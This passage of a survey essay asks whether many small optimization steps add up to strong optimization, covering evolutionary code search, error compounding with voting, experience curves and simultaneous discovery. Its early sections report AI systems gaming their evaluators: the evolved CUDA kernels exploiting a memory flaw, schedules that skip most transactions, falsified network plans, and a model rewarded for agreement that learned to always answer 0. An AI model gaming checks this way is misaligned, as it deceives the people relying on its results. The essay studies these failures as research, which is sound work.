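In February 2025 Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that evolves CUDA kernels, the small programs that do the heavy calculation on Nvidia's chips. Sakana claimed speed-ups of 10 to 100 times over ordinary code. Clark (2025) reports in *Import AI 401* that an outside user examined some of the kernels and found that the system was exploiting a memory flaw in the evaluation code, which in a number of cases let it avoid the check for correct results. Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model*, a reposted news report, adds that one user measured a threefold slowdown. It also quotes Lucas Beyer, an OpenAI researcher, who said that Sakana had run its benchmark twice with wildly different results and should have stopped to think. According to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100×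 Performance Gains* (2025), the company acknowledged that evolutionary optimization with language models can find ways to trick the code that verifies the results.

The loops in Oved and colleagues' study did something similar. On transaction scheduling, the best evolved program scored five times as high as independent sampling, but it scheduled only 3 of the 300 transactions, and the scorer didn't check for the rest. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used this trick, and more than a third of all candidates had the same score. The language model only had to produce the trick once, because selection then kept returning it to the prompt as an example to build on.

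The researchers fixed this by running the programs again and counting the transactions. Among complete schedules, the system that had scored five times as high was ahead by 2%. Rerunning wasn't enough for Cloudcast, whose simulator calculated costs from the network data in a submitted plan instead of from the real network. A plan could deliver all its data and still be assigned a fraction of its true cost, and a second run gave the same wrong figure. The researchers caught these plans only by comparing the submitted network with the real one.

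Georgiev and colleagues saw what they call a "cheating phenomenon" in mathematics. Some problems require a function to be positive everywhere, but a computer can check only finitely many points. A good enough search may find a function that is positive at every checked point and negative in between. The system also exploited evaluations that relied on answers from cheap language models. The paper's remedy is to design evaluators more carefully, which can take a lot of work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of AlphaEvolve's users, reports that experts spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and the scoring that would lead the system to valid solutions.

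Selection can also favor candidates that were merely lucky. Gideoni and colleagues studied searches for scaffolds, sequences of language-model calls that answer mathematics questions. The usual method scores each scaffold on only three passes through the questions, so the winner tends to be one that had three lucky passes. All the scaffolds found this way did worse on new questions than a simple majority vote over several answers. The researchers recommend evaluating promising candidates more times before choosing. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a study of thousands of optimization runs, catches false progress by holding back a set of realistic tasks that the agent never gets to use.

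Exact verifiers leave much less room for exploits. A program can check every triple of lists in a cap set, and if no triple breaks the rule, the set is valid however the loop found it. The proxy is then the same as the goal, so selection has no error to enlarge. For matrix multiplication, Novikov and colleagues rounded the numbers to whole or half units to ensure that each result was exact. Oved and colleagues found no exploits in circle packing or Heilbronn triangles, where the scorer checks the finished arrangement. Learned evaluators are at the other extreme. Ackermann and colleagues' mathematics models, for example, learned to exploit a language-model judge.

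A check can be exact but incomplete. The transaction scorer may have calculated throughput perfectly, but it wasn't programmed to count the transactions. Developers can reduce this risk by limiting what the evolved program controls. Google's job-scheduling rule only ranks machines that the scheduler has already found available and suitable, so a bad rule wastes capacity but can't send a job to a machine that can't run it. When AlphaEvolve rewrote low-level code for another routine, an automatic test compared each version with the original on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all inputs.

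### How ordinary the proposals are

These loops are an imperfect test of whether mild steps add up, because the proposals have become less mild. FunSearch used a small, fast code model and did not benefit from larger ones, but AlphaEvolve improves with better language models. When Georgiev and colleagues compared models on a simple problem, the cheaper one needed about twice as many calls as the more expensive one. On Nikodym sets, the cheaper model never found the most elaborate constructions. Anthropic's test uses the same task each time, so the rise from 3 to 52 reflects better models much more than better selection among their proposals.

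Developers train today's models heavily on programming and mathematics, often with reinforcement learning, so a single sample can contain a great deal of optimization that took place before the loop began. This may also be why independent sampling does so well in the 2026 comparisons, since selection can add little when a model often writes a nearly optimal program on its first attempt. When Oved and colleagues repeated parts of their study with two other language models, the advantage of evolution again depended on the task, but its size also depended on the model.

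FunSearch comes closest to a clean test of whether many mildly optimized steps can add up to strong optimization. Its language model was weak by current standards and proposed only marginal improvements, but selection over a very large number of proposals produced new mathematics. However, people wrote the surrounding program so that only the crucial function had to evolve, and even then 136 of the 140 runs failed to reach the record.

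## Long chains of ordinary steps and the errors that end them

A search that keeps its best result can succeed even if many attempts fail. FunSearch, for example, needed only a few successful runs. But in a payroll run or a software migration, each step depends on the ones before it, and one wrong step can spoil everything that follows. In such work, mild steps can add up to a lot only if someone can carry out enough of them correctly in a row.

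### How errors multiply

If each step independently succeeds with probability p and nobody corrects mistakes, a chain of n steps succeeds with probability p^n. At p = 0.99, a chain of 100 steps succeeds 37% of the time, and a chain of 1,000 succeeds about once in 23,000 tries.

Repeating each step makes a long chain much more likely to succeed. Suppose three people attempt every step and the majority answer goes forward. The majority is wrong only if at least two of them are, which happens with a probability of about 0.0003. A chain of a thousand steps then succeeds 74% of the time, or 99% of the time with five attempts per step.

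For this to work, the errors have to be independent. Suppose one error in ten comes from a step that misleads every attempt in the same way. A single attempt is still right 99% of the time, but the 74% drops to 29%, and more votes can't raise it above 37%. The answers also have to be comparable. A program can count votes on an invoice total because correct totals should match. But two good drafts of a letter may have no sentences in common, so somebody has to judge which drafts agree or which is better.

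### Stable subassemblies

Dividing the work into stable parts is another defence. *The Architecture of Complexity*, by the social scientist Herbert Simon (1962), compares two imaginary watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Phone calls keep interrupting them. If Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls apart and he has to start again. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch. He has to complete 111 subassemblies for each watch, but when he is interrupted he loses only the one he is working on.

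With a 1% chance of interruption at each part, Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long per watch as Hora, who builds from subassemblies, according to the passage from Simon quoted in Hapgood's *simons watchmakers and the future of courseware* (2016). MIT course questions credit Nancy Lynch with noticing that the calculation is wrong by a factor of two. On average, Tempus has to add about 2.3 million parts to finish a watch and Hora about 1,170, so the ratio is roughly 2,000. At a 0.1% chance of interruption, Tempus would take only 1.5 times as long. Subassemblies help most when the chain is much longer than the usual gap between errors.

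Hora always knows when he has been interrupted, but a wrong number in a ledger may go unnoticed and end up in later work. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies Hora's method to AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by using software. It saves the agent's context and working environment at intervals, so that the agent can return to an earlier state and use what it learned from the failed attempt. Agents using this system completed more tasks than agents using the comparison methods. But someone still has to notice the error, and returning to an earlier state can't undo some actions, such as sending an email.

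### A million steps without an error

The Towers of Hanoi puzzle has three pegs and a stack of disks. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading language models that tried to write out the whole solution failed beyond five or six disks.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used a separate call to a language model for each move. The prompt contains the general strategy, the current arrangement of the disks and the previous move. The model returns the next move and the new arrangement, which goes into the next prompt. The system samples answers until one is k votes ahead of every other. If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, it wins with probability

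1 / (1 + ((1−p)/p)^k).

At p = 0.999, a lead of two votes gives a 35% chance of completing all the moves without an error, and a lead of three gives 99.9%. Meyerson and colleagues chose a lead of three and a small, inexpensive model, GPT-4.1-mini, which made every move correctly.

The system also discarded any answer longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because these were signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. This mainly reduced shared errors. Under more lenient rules, the first two votes were both wrong on more steps than independent errors would explain. Even with the strict rules, one step took 18 rounds of voting.

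The necessary lead increases with the logarithm of the number of steps s, so the number of calls grows in proportion to s · ln s, only slightly faster than s. This run needed at least three calls per move, or over three million in total. The cost depends far more on how many moves each call handles. With m moves per call, two answers agree only when all m moves match, and the cost rises by a factor of roughly 1/p^(m−1). At p = 0.99, that factor is 2.7 for 100 moves per call and about 23,000 for 1,000.

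People had supplied the strategy and defined what counted as a step. Each move had one right answer under that strategy, and a short conventional program can solve the whole puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this and present the experiment as a test of executing a plan, not of the insight needed to make one. It is strong evidence that error rates don't prevent very long chains once somebody has divided the task into small steps whose answers can be compared. We can infer little from it about tasks that nobody knows how to divide. In a preliminary version, models also propose ways to divide the task and vote on them, with promising results on multiplying large numbers. Meyerson and colleagues argue that narrow steps are easier to audit and confine, although the whole system can still behave badly when every step behaves well.

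### How far models get on their own

Without votes, the length of chain that succeeds with probability s is

H = ln(s) / ln(p).

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses this formula to argue that single-question tests understate progress. Raising a model's accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% increases the number of steps it has an even chance of completing tenfold, from 69 to 693.

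The formula assumes constant accuracy and no self-correction, so Sinha and colleagues measured how models actually perform. They gave each model a list of words, each paired with a number. Each turn named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task requires no planning, and nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet by turn 15, even the best model in the main comparison, Qwen3-32B, had a below 50% chance of having made no errors.

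Accuracy per turn also fell as the runs went on. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the earlier turns so that a chosen share of the totals was wrong. The more errors a model's history contained, the more it made at turn 100. Very large models had the same weakness, but models trained to reason before answering did not. In another test, the researchers put many words into one turn and measured the longest list each model could add up with at least 80% accuracy. The limit was 2,176 words for GPT-5 and 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet.

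Majority voting helped only marginally here, which seems to conflict with the Hanoi result. Voting probably helped so little because all the votes on a turn came from the same error-filled history, so their errors weren't independent. In the Hanoi system, each call saw only the current arrangement and the last move. Sinha and colleagues also got longer correct runs when they showed the model only its most recent turns, which fits this explanation.

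### Whether agents recover from mistakes

Nobody can count the steps in most real tasks. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, measured a task's length by how long it takes a person, using data from METR, an organization that tests AI agents. He proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute of human working time. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would then complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and 99% of tasks that take about 52 seconds. The model fitted the data well, which suggested to Ord that tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents were poor at recovering from mistakes.

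Ord withdrew the hypothesis in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he explains that a more flexible curve had fitted the data with a falling risk of failure for every agent. On this curve, the chance of success on a task of length t is exp(−(t/λ)^κ), where λ sets the time scale. The risk is constant if κ is 1 and falls over time if κ is below 1. The estimates of κ were about 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for people. With κ = 0.6, the agent in the example would complete 35% of two-hour tasks but reach 99% only on tasks of about three seconds. Ord considers such 99% figures deeply uncertain.

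The average risk of failure can fall over time even if an agent doesn't become less likely to fail as it works. If some tasks are easy and others hard, each with its own constant risk, the long tasks that succeed will mostly be easy ones, which lowers the average. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) uses repeated runs of the same tasks to separate these explanations. Two successes on a one-hour task are as likely as one success on a two-hour task if the risk is constant, and less likely if it falls.

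Zhao found no clear sign of falling risk in any model. For five leading models in METR's older data, double successes were more common than constant risk would predict, which suggests that risk rises during the task. The analysis depends on assumptions that can't be checked against the data, including that the runs are independent. Another possible explanation is that difficulty for an agent grows faster than the time a person needs.

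Studies that observe agents directly find that they recover from some of their errors. Agents recovered from 659 of 1,202 errors (55%) in desktop computer tasks and 66 of 201 (33%) in web tasks, according to *When to Intervene?* (2026). Recovery was usually quick, but the slowest took 78 steps. *ReflectPO* (2026) reports much lower figures for a model with 8 billion parameters, which recovered from 19% of its faulty steps and fully repaired 14% of its flawed runs. Stronger models aren't always better at correcting themselves. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes a comparison in which a weaker model corrected 27% of its own errors without outside help and the strongest corrected 17%.

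If each step is 99% reliable, a chain of 69 steps has about even odds of succeeding. Recovering from 55% of errors would raise that length to about 153 steps, and taking the majority of three independent attempts at each step would raise it to about 2,300. Where voting is possible, it lengthens chains far more than error recovery does at the rates observed so far.

### Voting and choosing by score

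Majority voting and best-of-n change the output in different ways. With enough votes, the result is almost certain to be the reference's most common answer. *Odds Law* (2026) gives a bound for a choice between right and wrong. If each of n independent votes is right with probability p above one half, the majority is right with probability at least

1 − exp(−2n(p − ½)²).

If p is below one half, more votes make the majority more reliably wrong.

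Suppose a model gives the right answer 60% of the time, a common mistake 39.9% of the time, and an exploit that a flawed scorer rates highest the remaining 0.1% of the time. Picking the highest-scoring of 1,000 samples returns the exploit 63% of the time, 632 times as often as a single sample does. A vote among 1,000 samples almost always returns the right answer, which is only 1.67 times as often as a single sample does. Because the vote doesn't use the scores, it can make the model more reliable without the same pressure toward outputs that exploit the scorer.

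A long chain of votes still ends far from the reference by the earlier measures. If each Hanoi move has an error rate of one in 1,000, a run without voting would be perfect about once in 10^456 attempts. The perfect run's divergence is about 1,049 nats, even though nothing selected its moves for a high proxy score. A strict limit on total divergence would therefore rule out this harmless run along with harmful ones. Voting also doesn't prevent joint harm. If ordinary buyers slightly prefer one supplier, a large enough vote on each order sends all ten to that supplier, and the factory stops.

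Imperfect scorers also limit what best-of-n can achieve. *Majority of the Bests* (Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues, 2025) describes a mathematics question that a model answered correctly 30% of the time. Best-of-n with a learned reward model stayed below 80%, even with many samples. The paper's alternative runs best-of-m on many small subsets of the samples and takes a vote among the winners. It beat ordinary best-of-n in 25 of 30 setups. The reward model still selects each winner, but one overrated sample is less likely to decide the result.

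Voting can't select a good answer that the reference rarely gives. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) points out that best-of-n benefits from any chance of a right answer, while a large vote succeeds only if the right answer is the most common one. A vote among FunSearch's 140 runs would not have returned the record cap set that four of them found. In the Hanoi experiment, voting made the execution reliable, but the ability to solve the puzzle came from the strategy in the prompt.

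Voting can become a proxy when developers use agreement as a training reward. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a small model that was rewarded whenever its answer matched the majority of its own samples. It learned to answer 0 to science questions, whatever the question, sometimes after working out the correct answer in its reasoning. It received the full reward because all its samples agreed.

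## Incremental improvement in engineering

Voting can make a long chain of steps reliable, but the product will still be no better than the plan behind it. Engineers improve products by trying changes, most of them small, and keeping the ones that work. Decades of price records show how much these changes add up to.

### Two laws of falling cost

In 1936, the engineer Theodore Wright reported that the cost of building an aeroplane fell by a regular percentage each time the total number built doubled. This pattern is now called Wright's law or the experience curve:

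c(y) = c(1) · y^(−α).

Here y is the number of units made so far, c(y) is the cost of the latest one, and each doubling of y multiplies that cost by 2^(−α). *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) gives 0.8 as a typical multiplier, which makes α about 0.32.

If cost falls 20% with each doubling of cumulative output, ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold increase in output, bring it down to 10.7% of the starting cost. Thirty doublings, or roughly a billionfold increase, bring it down to about 1/800. Yet the millionth unit alone lowers the cost by only about 0.00003%.

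Moore's law originally described the number of transistors on a chip, which Gordon Moore of Intel predicted would double every two years. Researchers also use the name for any cost that falls exponentially with time:

c(t) = c(0) · e^(−mt).

In the data Farmer and Lafond (2015) collected for *How predictable is technological progress?*, the price of a transistor fell by an average of 39% a year over the 38 years on record, a total drop of roughly a hundred-million-fold.

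Wright's law suggests that costs fall because people learn by making things, while Moore's law suggests that costs fall with time, however much anyone makes. But if total output grows exponentially at rate g, Moore's formula becomes Wright's, with α = m/g. For example, if total output doubles and cost falls 20% every two years, both laws fit perfectly. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, found that output grew roughly exponentially for almost all of 62 technologies, so it is hard to separate the effects of experience and time using price records alone.

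### How random changes can produce a steady curve

McNerney and colleagues offer an explanation of Wright's law that requires no skill from the engineer. In their model, a product consists of n components, each with its own cost. Changing one component also affects others, so every change involves a cluster of d components. The product improves through repeated attempts:

1. Pick a component at random.
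2. Find the cluster of d components that a change to it would affect.
3. Draw a new random cost for every component in the cluster.
4. Keep the new costs if their sum is lower than the old sum. Otherwise, keep the old ones.

Suppose a component affects no others, and each attempt to improve it draws a new cost that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If the current cost is c, a new draw is cheaper with probability c, and a successful draw halves the cost on average. As the cost falls, successes become rarer, but the average percentage reduction from each stays the same. After t draws, the average cost is 1/(1+t). This process is best-of-n sampling, with low cost as the score.

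Interactions slow the search down. When a cluster's total cost has halved, a new set of d random costs is 2^d times less likely to beat it. The cost then falls in proportion to t^(−1/d), which is Wright's law with attempts in place of units:

| Components affected by each change | Cost reduction when attempts double | Increase in attempts for a tenfold cost reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10 times |
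| 2 | 29% | 100 times |
| 3 | 21% | 1,000 times |
| 5 | 13% | 100,000 times |

The general formula is α = 1/(γd), where γ measures how rare cheap versions of a component are (the table uses γ = 1). The number of components affects how long the curve takes to reach its eventual slope, but not the slope itself.

In this model, weak search produces large gains. Suppose a product has 100 independent components, and an engineer makes 99 random draws for each, or 9,900 in total, and keeps the cheapest version of each component. The average cost falls to 2% of a random design's. If the engineer instead drew 9,900 complete designs at random and kept the cheapest, it would cost only about 22% less than an average one. As with the thief's dials, searching part by part works better because the engineer can see whether each part has improved. This advantage would disappear if every change affected every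 component.

Real components don't all interact equally. A component can improve through any cluster that includes it, so its progress depends mainly on the smallest such cluster. The component whose smallest cluster is largest becomes the bottleneck and determines the long-run rate of improvement. McNerney and colleagues simulated products with seven components. Total cost fell fairly steadily when four components were equally slow to improve, but when one was much slower than the rest, the cost stayed flat for long periods and then dropped suddenly.

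Blind trial and error is enough to produce an experience curve in the model, but this doesn't show that real curves arise this way. With γd = 3, the model gives the typical 20% fall per doubling, but γ is hard to measure independently, so this match is weak evidence for the model. McNerney and colleagues suggest testing it by comparing the design complexity of real products with their rates of improvement, but they don't do so. They also point out that an intelligent designer should do better than random draws, and that real improvements often change how the components interact.

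### How well the curves predict

Nagy and colleagues tested six proposed laws by fitting each to data from before a chosen past date and comparing its forecasts with what happened afterward. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. The differences between technologies were about ten times as large as the differences between laws. A later comparison, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law, and the two laws' forecasts usually erred in the same direction by similar amounts.

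Farmer and Lafond model progress as a random walk with a trend. Each year, the logarithm of cost changes by a fixed amount plus a random shock, and the effect of each shock is permanent. They made thousands of test forecasts for 53 technologies, some up to 20 years ahead, mostly from six years of data. The errors grew with the length of the forecast about as the model predicted, once they allowed for positive correlation between shocks in consecutive years.

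Solar module prices show how a trend can emerge from noisy steps. In 2013 dollars, a watt of capacity cost about $1,910 in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013. Since 1980 the price has fallen by about 10% a year on average, with a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points. If the yearly changes are normally distributed, the price should rise in about one year in four. Yet Farmer and Lafond estimated only about a 5% chance that modules would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013.

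Forecasts can overestimate or underestimate progress. Farmer and Lafond found that progress was slightly slower than predicted at horizons beyond about 11 years, where they had less data. The review *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) describes a comparison of expert forecasts and cost models for six energy technologies. Every method tended to predict slower cost reductions than occurred.

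### What lay behind cheaper solar modules and chips

Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, broke the cost of a module down into measurable quantities, such as its efficiency, the silicon it uses and the size of the factory. They then calculated how much each one contributed to the fall in cost between 1980 and 2012, which a cost curve alone doesn't show. No single improvement accounted for most of the fall. Higher efficiency contributed the most, about a quarter of the total.

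They also found that public and private research contributed most to these improvements over the whole period, and that economies of scale became nearly as important after 2001. Learning by doing, the usual explanation of Wright's law, contributed less. Growing output still mattered, because a larger market gave companies reasons to do research and build bigger factories.

Steady gains in semiconductors required growing effort. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) estimate in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that doubling chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. At one doubling every two years, each doubling took about 15% more researchers than the one before.

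This increase is small by the standards of the component model. With γd = 3, attempts per year would have to increase eightfold after every halving of cost to keep the halvings on schedule. Semiconductors may have been unusually easy to improve, since a smaller transistor is also faster and cheaper and uses less power. Researchers also gained better computers and simulations, so each could probably test more ideas than a researcher in 1971, and choose better ones. If so, counting researchers understates how much the search grew.

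The industry also planned its search. From the early 1990s until 2016, it published roadmaps of what each part of the manufacturing process would have to achieve for future generations of chips, so makers of lenses, materials and machinery could work towards the same targets. Such coordination helps most when components interact strongly, because separate random changes are then least likely to succeed.

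### How ordinary the steps were

Smooth cost curves may hide a few discontinuous inventions. Chipmakers, for example, have replaced the basic structure of the transistor more than once. In their random-walk results, Farmer and Lafond found little sign of the heavy-tailed forecast errors that rare leaps would tend to produce, which is some evidence against the idea that such leaps account for most progress. But annual industry averages can smooth out a leap, since a new invention usually takes several years to spread.

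A sudden drop in cost can happen without an extraordinary idea. In the component model, a product with one bottleneck improves in large jumps even though every attempt follows the same blind rule. A jump may only mean that many ordinary attempts at a difficult part failed before one succeeded.

The choice of technologies is a more serious problem. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, including crude oil, corn and nuclear electricity. The recorded cost of nuclear electricity had risen by an average of about 14% a year. The price of coal has fluctuated by a factor of about three over 150 years, with no long-term trend. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) distinguishes commodities such as coal from technologies whose costs fall with time or experience. Persistent effort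 evidently doesn't guarantee that costs will fall.

The 66 technologies were already a favourable sample, because Nagy and colleagues included only products with at least ten years of continuous price and production data, and a product that never became practical rarely leaves such a record. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* similarly contrasts the poor record of *Technology Review*'s forecasts of science-based breakthroughs with the decades of rapid improvement in standard chips. We can learn from these records how far incremental improvement can go once a technology has a path of workable improvements, but not how often such a path exists.

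### A few large steps in AI

In AI, researchers can rerun old methods and measure what each change contributed. They usually measure progress by how much less computing a new method needs to match an old one's performance. Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that language-model training became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) investigated whether this gain came from many small improvements or a few large ones.

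Researchers trained small models, changing one part of the method at a time. Most changes improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains, including the gain from a new network design, gives a factor of 21.7, but using all the changes together improved efficiency by a factor of only 7.9. Improvements can overlap, so multiplying gains that were measured separately can overstate their combined effect.

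The new design was the Transformer, which replaced an older type of network called the LSTM in 2017 and underlies today's language models. Its advantage grew with scale. To reach one level of performance, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing, but to reach a better one it needed 29 times as much. Another important change came in 2022, when researchers found that developers had been making models too large for the amount of text they trained on. Gundlach and colleagues call the switch to the better balance the move from Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling, after the work behind each rule. They extrapolated all the gains to the computing budgets of 2023:

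| Change | Efficiency gain | Share of total gain (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Other changes | 2.6 times | 12% |
| All changes | about 3,360 times | 100% |

On these figures, two innovations account for 88% of the gain. But the extrapolation is very long, since the largest models in the experiments had 29 million parameters. Changing the difference between the two networks' scaling rates by 25% in either direction gives totals from 485 to 35,860, even when the curves still match the experiments at one point. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls the extrapolation heroic, although it agrees that both scale and better data probably matter.

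Scale-dependent gains can also make one invention look like years of continuous progress. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger models that all use the same modern design. The models' efficiency improves by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but not at all relative to ordinary Transformers. The annual gain over LSTMs comes from spending more on computing, with no new ideas.

Replies to the paper mostly accept that the Transformer mattered a lot but disagree about the rest. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* estimates that all other improvements to the core learning method since 2018 together probably amount to less than a factor of ten, and notes that the paper leaves out innovations that let models handle long texts. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that one of the "other changes", the mixture-of-experts design, which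 uses only part of the network for each word, also depends on scale. Gundlach and colleagues count it as a factor of two, but Forethought cites estimates of 7 and 20 at large scales. If Forethought is right, a few innovations explain even more of the progress than the table suggests.

Small steps may account for more of the progress once better data is counted. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) also credits data with helping to make reinforcement learning work, because models became good enough to earn some reward before that training began. Patel and Han (2026) tested the contribution of data directly in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They combined training methods and public text collections from 2019 to 2025 and scored the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better methods made it 3.7 times more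 efficient. These gains would give a 44-fold improvement if they multiplied fully, but the combined gain was again smaller, at 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over the six years.

Much of the work on data consists of trying a filter, training a model and keeping the filter if the results improve. This process resembles the component model far more than the invention of the Transformer does. But Patel and Han used models smaller than most practical ones, and they warn that careful filtering may matter less for large models, which can learn from more low-quality text. Most of the collections they tested are also selections from the same scrape of the web. There is a limit to how much better filters can improve that text, so further gains will increasingly depend on new or artificially generated text.

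## Normal science and simultaneous discovery

A price record shows how far a technology has come, but not how hard each improvement was to find. Historians and sociologists judge that indirectly, by looking for discoveries that several people made independently. Such a discovery was probably a short step from what people in the field already knew. The sociologists Ogburn and Thomas collected examples in *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922). In a passage that Kelly (2010) quotes, they report that at least six men claimed to have applied electricity to the railway independently, and they suggest that the electric railway was inevitable once railways and electric motors existed.

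If most discoveries are like this one, science could advance very far without anyone taking a large step. But the argument depends on how many people were trying to make each discovery, which historical records seldom show.

### Puzzles and revolutions

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the historian Thomas Kuhn called most scientific work normal science. It takes place within a paradigm, which is the set of theories, methods and model solutions that a scientific community shares. Scientists measure important quantities more precisely, bring predictions closer to observations, and extend the theory to new cases. Kuhn compared this work to solving puzzles, because researchers who accept the paradigm can assume that an answer exists and know what an acceptable one looks like.

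Normal science is cumulative, since each solved puzzle helps with later ones. But Kuhn held that it doesn't aim at fundamentally new theories and can't reach them just by adding more solutions. It can expose anomalies, which are results that the paradigm should explain but doesn't. If serious anomalies persist, some scientists propose a new paradigm, with different basic concepts and different standards for a good solution. Astronomers spent centuries adjusting the circles on which they thought the planets moved around the Earth, and no adjustment of that kind would have put the Sun at the centre. Kuhn also pointed out that Copernicus's system, when it appeared, was no more accurate than Ptolemy's.

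An evaluator that kept only the more accurate of two theories would therefore have had no reason to prefer Copernicus's. Natural selection can get stuck at a local maximum in the same way, but a scientific revolution is harder to reach because it also changes the evaluator. Kuhn's account gives a reason to doubt that small gains under one paradigm's standards lead to the next paradigm. But it doesn't show that only one person could have reached a revolutionary idea. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace, for example, arrived at natural selection independently.

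### The historical lists

Ogburn and Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that more than one person made at about the same time. Kelly says they found these cases, which date from 1420 to 1901, in scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks. The sociologist Robert Merton later called such cases "multiples" and used "singletons" for discoveries that only one person made. Merton had found 261 multiples by 1961, according to the blog (Roughly) Daily.

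Merton went beyond counting multiples and proposed that all discoveries are in principle multiples, and that singletons are the ones that need a special explanation, as *Classics in Historiography of Science* recounts. Part of his evidence was that Henry Cavendish left many discoveries unpublished when he died, and other scientists made them again. Brooke explains that Merton also took scientists' anxiety about being first as evidence that many singletons would have been multiples if someone hadn't got there first.

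In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, the legal scholar Lemley (2011) started with 15 famous inventions that had opened new markets or made older technology obsolete, and looked at who else had been working on them. They included the steam engine, telephone, aeroplane and computer. In nearly every case he found independent inventors, a long series of partial improvements, or both. By 1899, for example, other people had worked out the aeroplane's fixed wings, tail and curved wing section. The Wright brothers added a way to control the aeroplane, using a single cable to twist the wings and turn the rudder together.

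Lemley found exceptions, but most began with an accident, such as the mould that contaminated Alexander Fleming's bacteria and led to penicillin. The photocopier was his only clear example of a deliberate invention that nobody else was close to making.

None of these collections can show how common multiples are. Ogburn and Thomas searched for multiples and did not count singletons for comparison. Lemley avoided that problem by choosing famous inventions, but an invention's fame may depend on how many people wanted it. In *A Critique of Mark Lemley's “The Myth of the Sole Inventor”* (IPWatchdog, 2011), Howells and Katznelson also reject his accounts of Edison, the Wrights, Watt, Fleming, and Ford's dispute over the automobile patent.

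### What chance alone would produce

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton pointed out that multiples can be common even if no discovery is inevitable. Suppose N people each have a small, independent chance p of making a particular discovery. The average number of discoverers is μ = N·p, and the probability of exactly k discoverers is close to the Poisson formula:

P(k) = μ^k · e^(−μ) / k!

With μ = 1, out of every 1,000 possible discoveries, 368 are made by nobody, 368 by exactly one person, 184 by two people, and 80 by three or more. Multiples account for 42% of the discoveries that anyone makes. Yet more than a third of the possible discoveries go unmade, and if 10,000 people are trying, each has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of making any given one.

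Simonton found that this formula, with averages near one, fitted the historical lists well. If discoveries were so close to inevitable that only 1% of possible ones went unmade, μ would be about 4.6 and the typical discovery would have four or five discoverers, but the historical lists consist mostly of pairs.

We can learn little from the lists about how many discoveries everyone missed. In the Poisson model, the ratio of triples to pairs is μ/3. Adding any number of possible discoveries that nobody had a chance of making would leave that ratio unchanged, so two models can predict the same multiples but very different numbers of missed discoveries.

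Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, acknowledged part of this difficulty. He writes that discoveries are inevitable only under certain conditions, which are poorly understood because historians know who made a discovery but usually not how many others tried and failed. He used this point against funders who wanted to eliminate duplicated research. A discovery that looked inevitable could become unlikely if they supported only the few teams that seemed necessary. For example, if each team has a 1% chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one succeeds is 95% with 300 teams, 63% with 100, and less than 10% with ten.

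The same arithmetic limits what a multiple discovery can show about the size of a step. An average of one discoverer could come from ten teams with a 10% chance each, for whom the discovery would be a fairly ordinary result, or from 10,000 people with a 0.01% chance each.

### When two discoveries count as the same

Researchers also have to decide which discoveries are the same. The patent blog post *Do simultanous inventors benefit society equally?* (2016) argues that Lemley wrongly assumed simultaneous inventors had the same invention and were interchangeable. The inventions in Lemley's own examples differed. Edison's light bulb used a bamboo filament, while Sawyer and Man's earlier one used carbonized paper. Glenn Curtiss controlled his aeroplanes with ailerons, which are hinged sections of the wing, while the Wrights twisted the whole wing.

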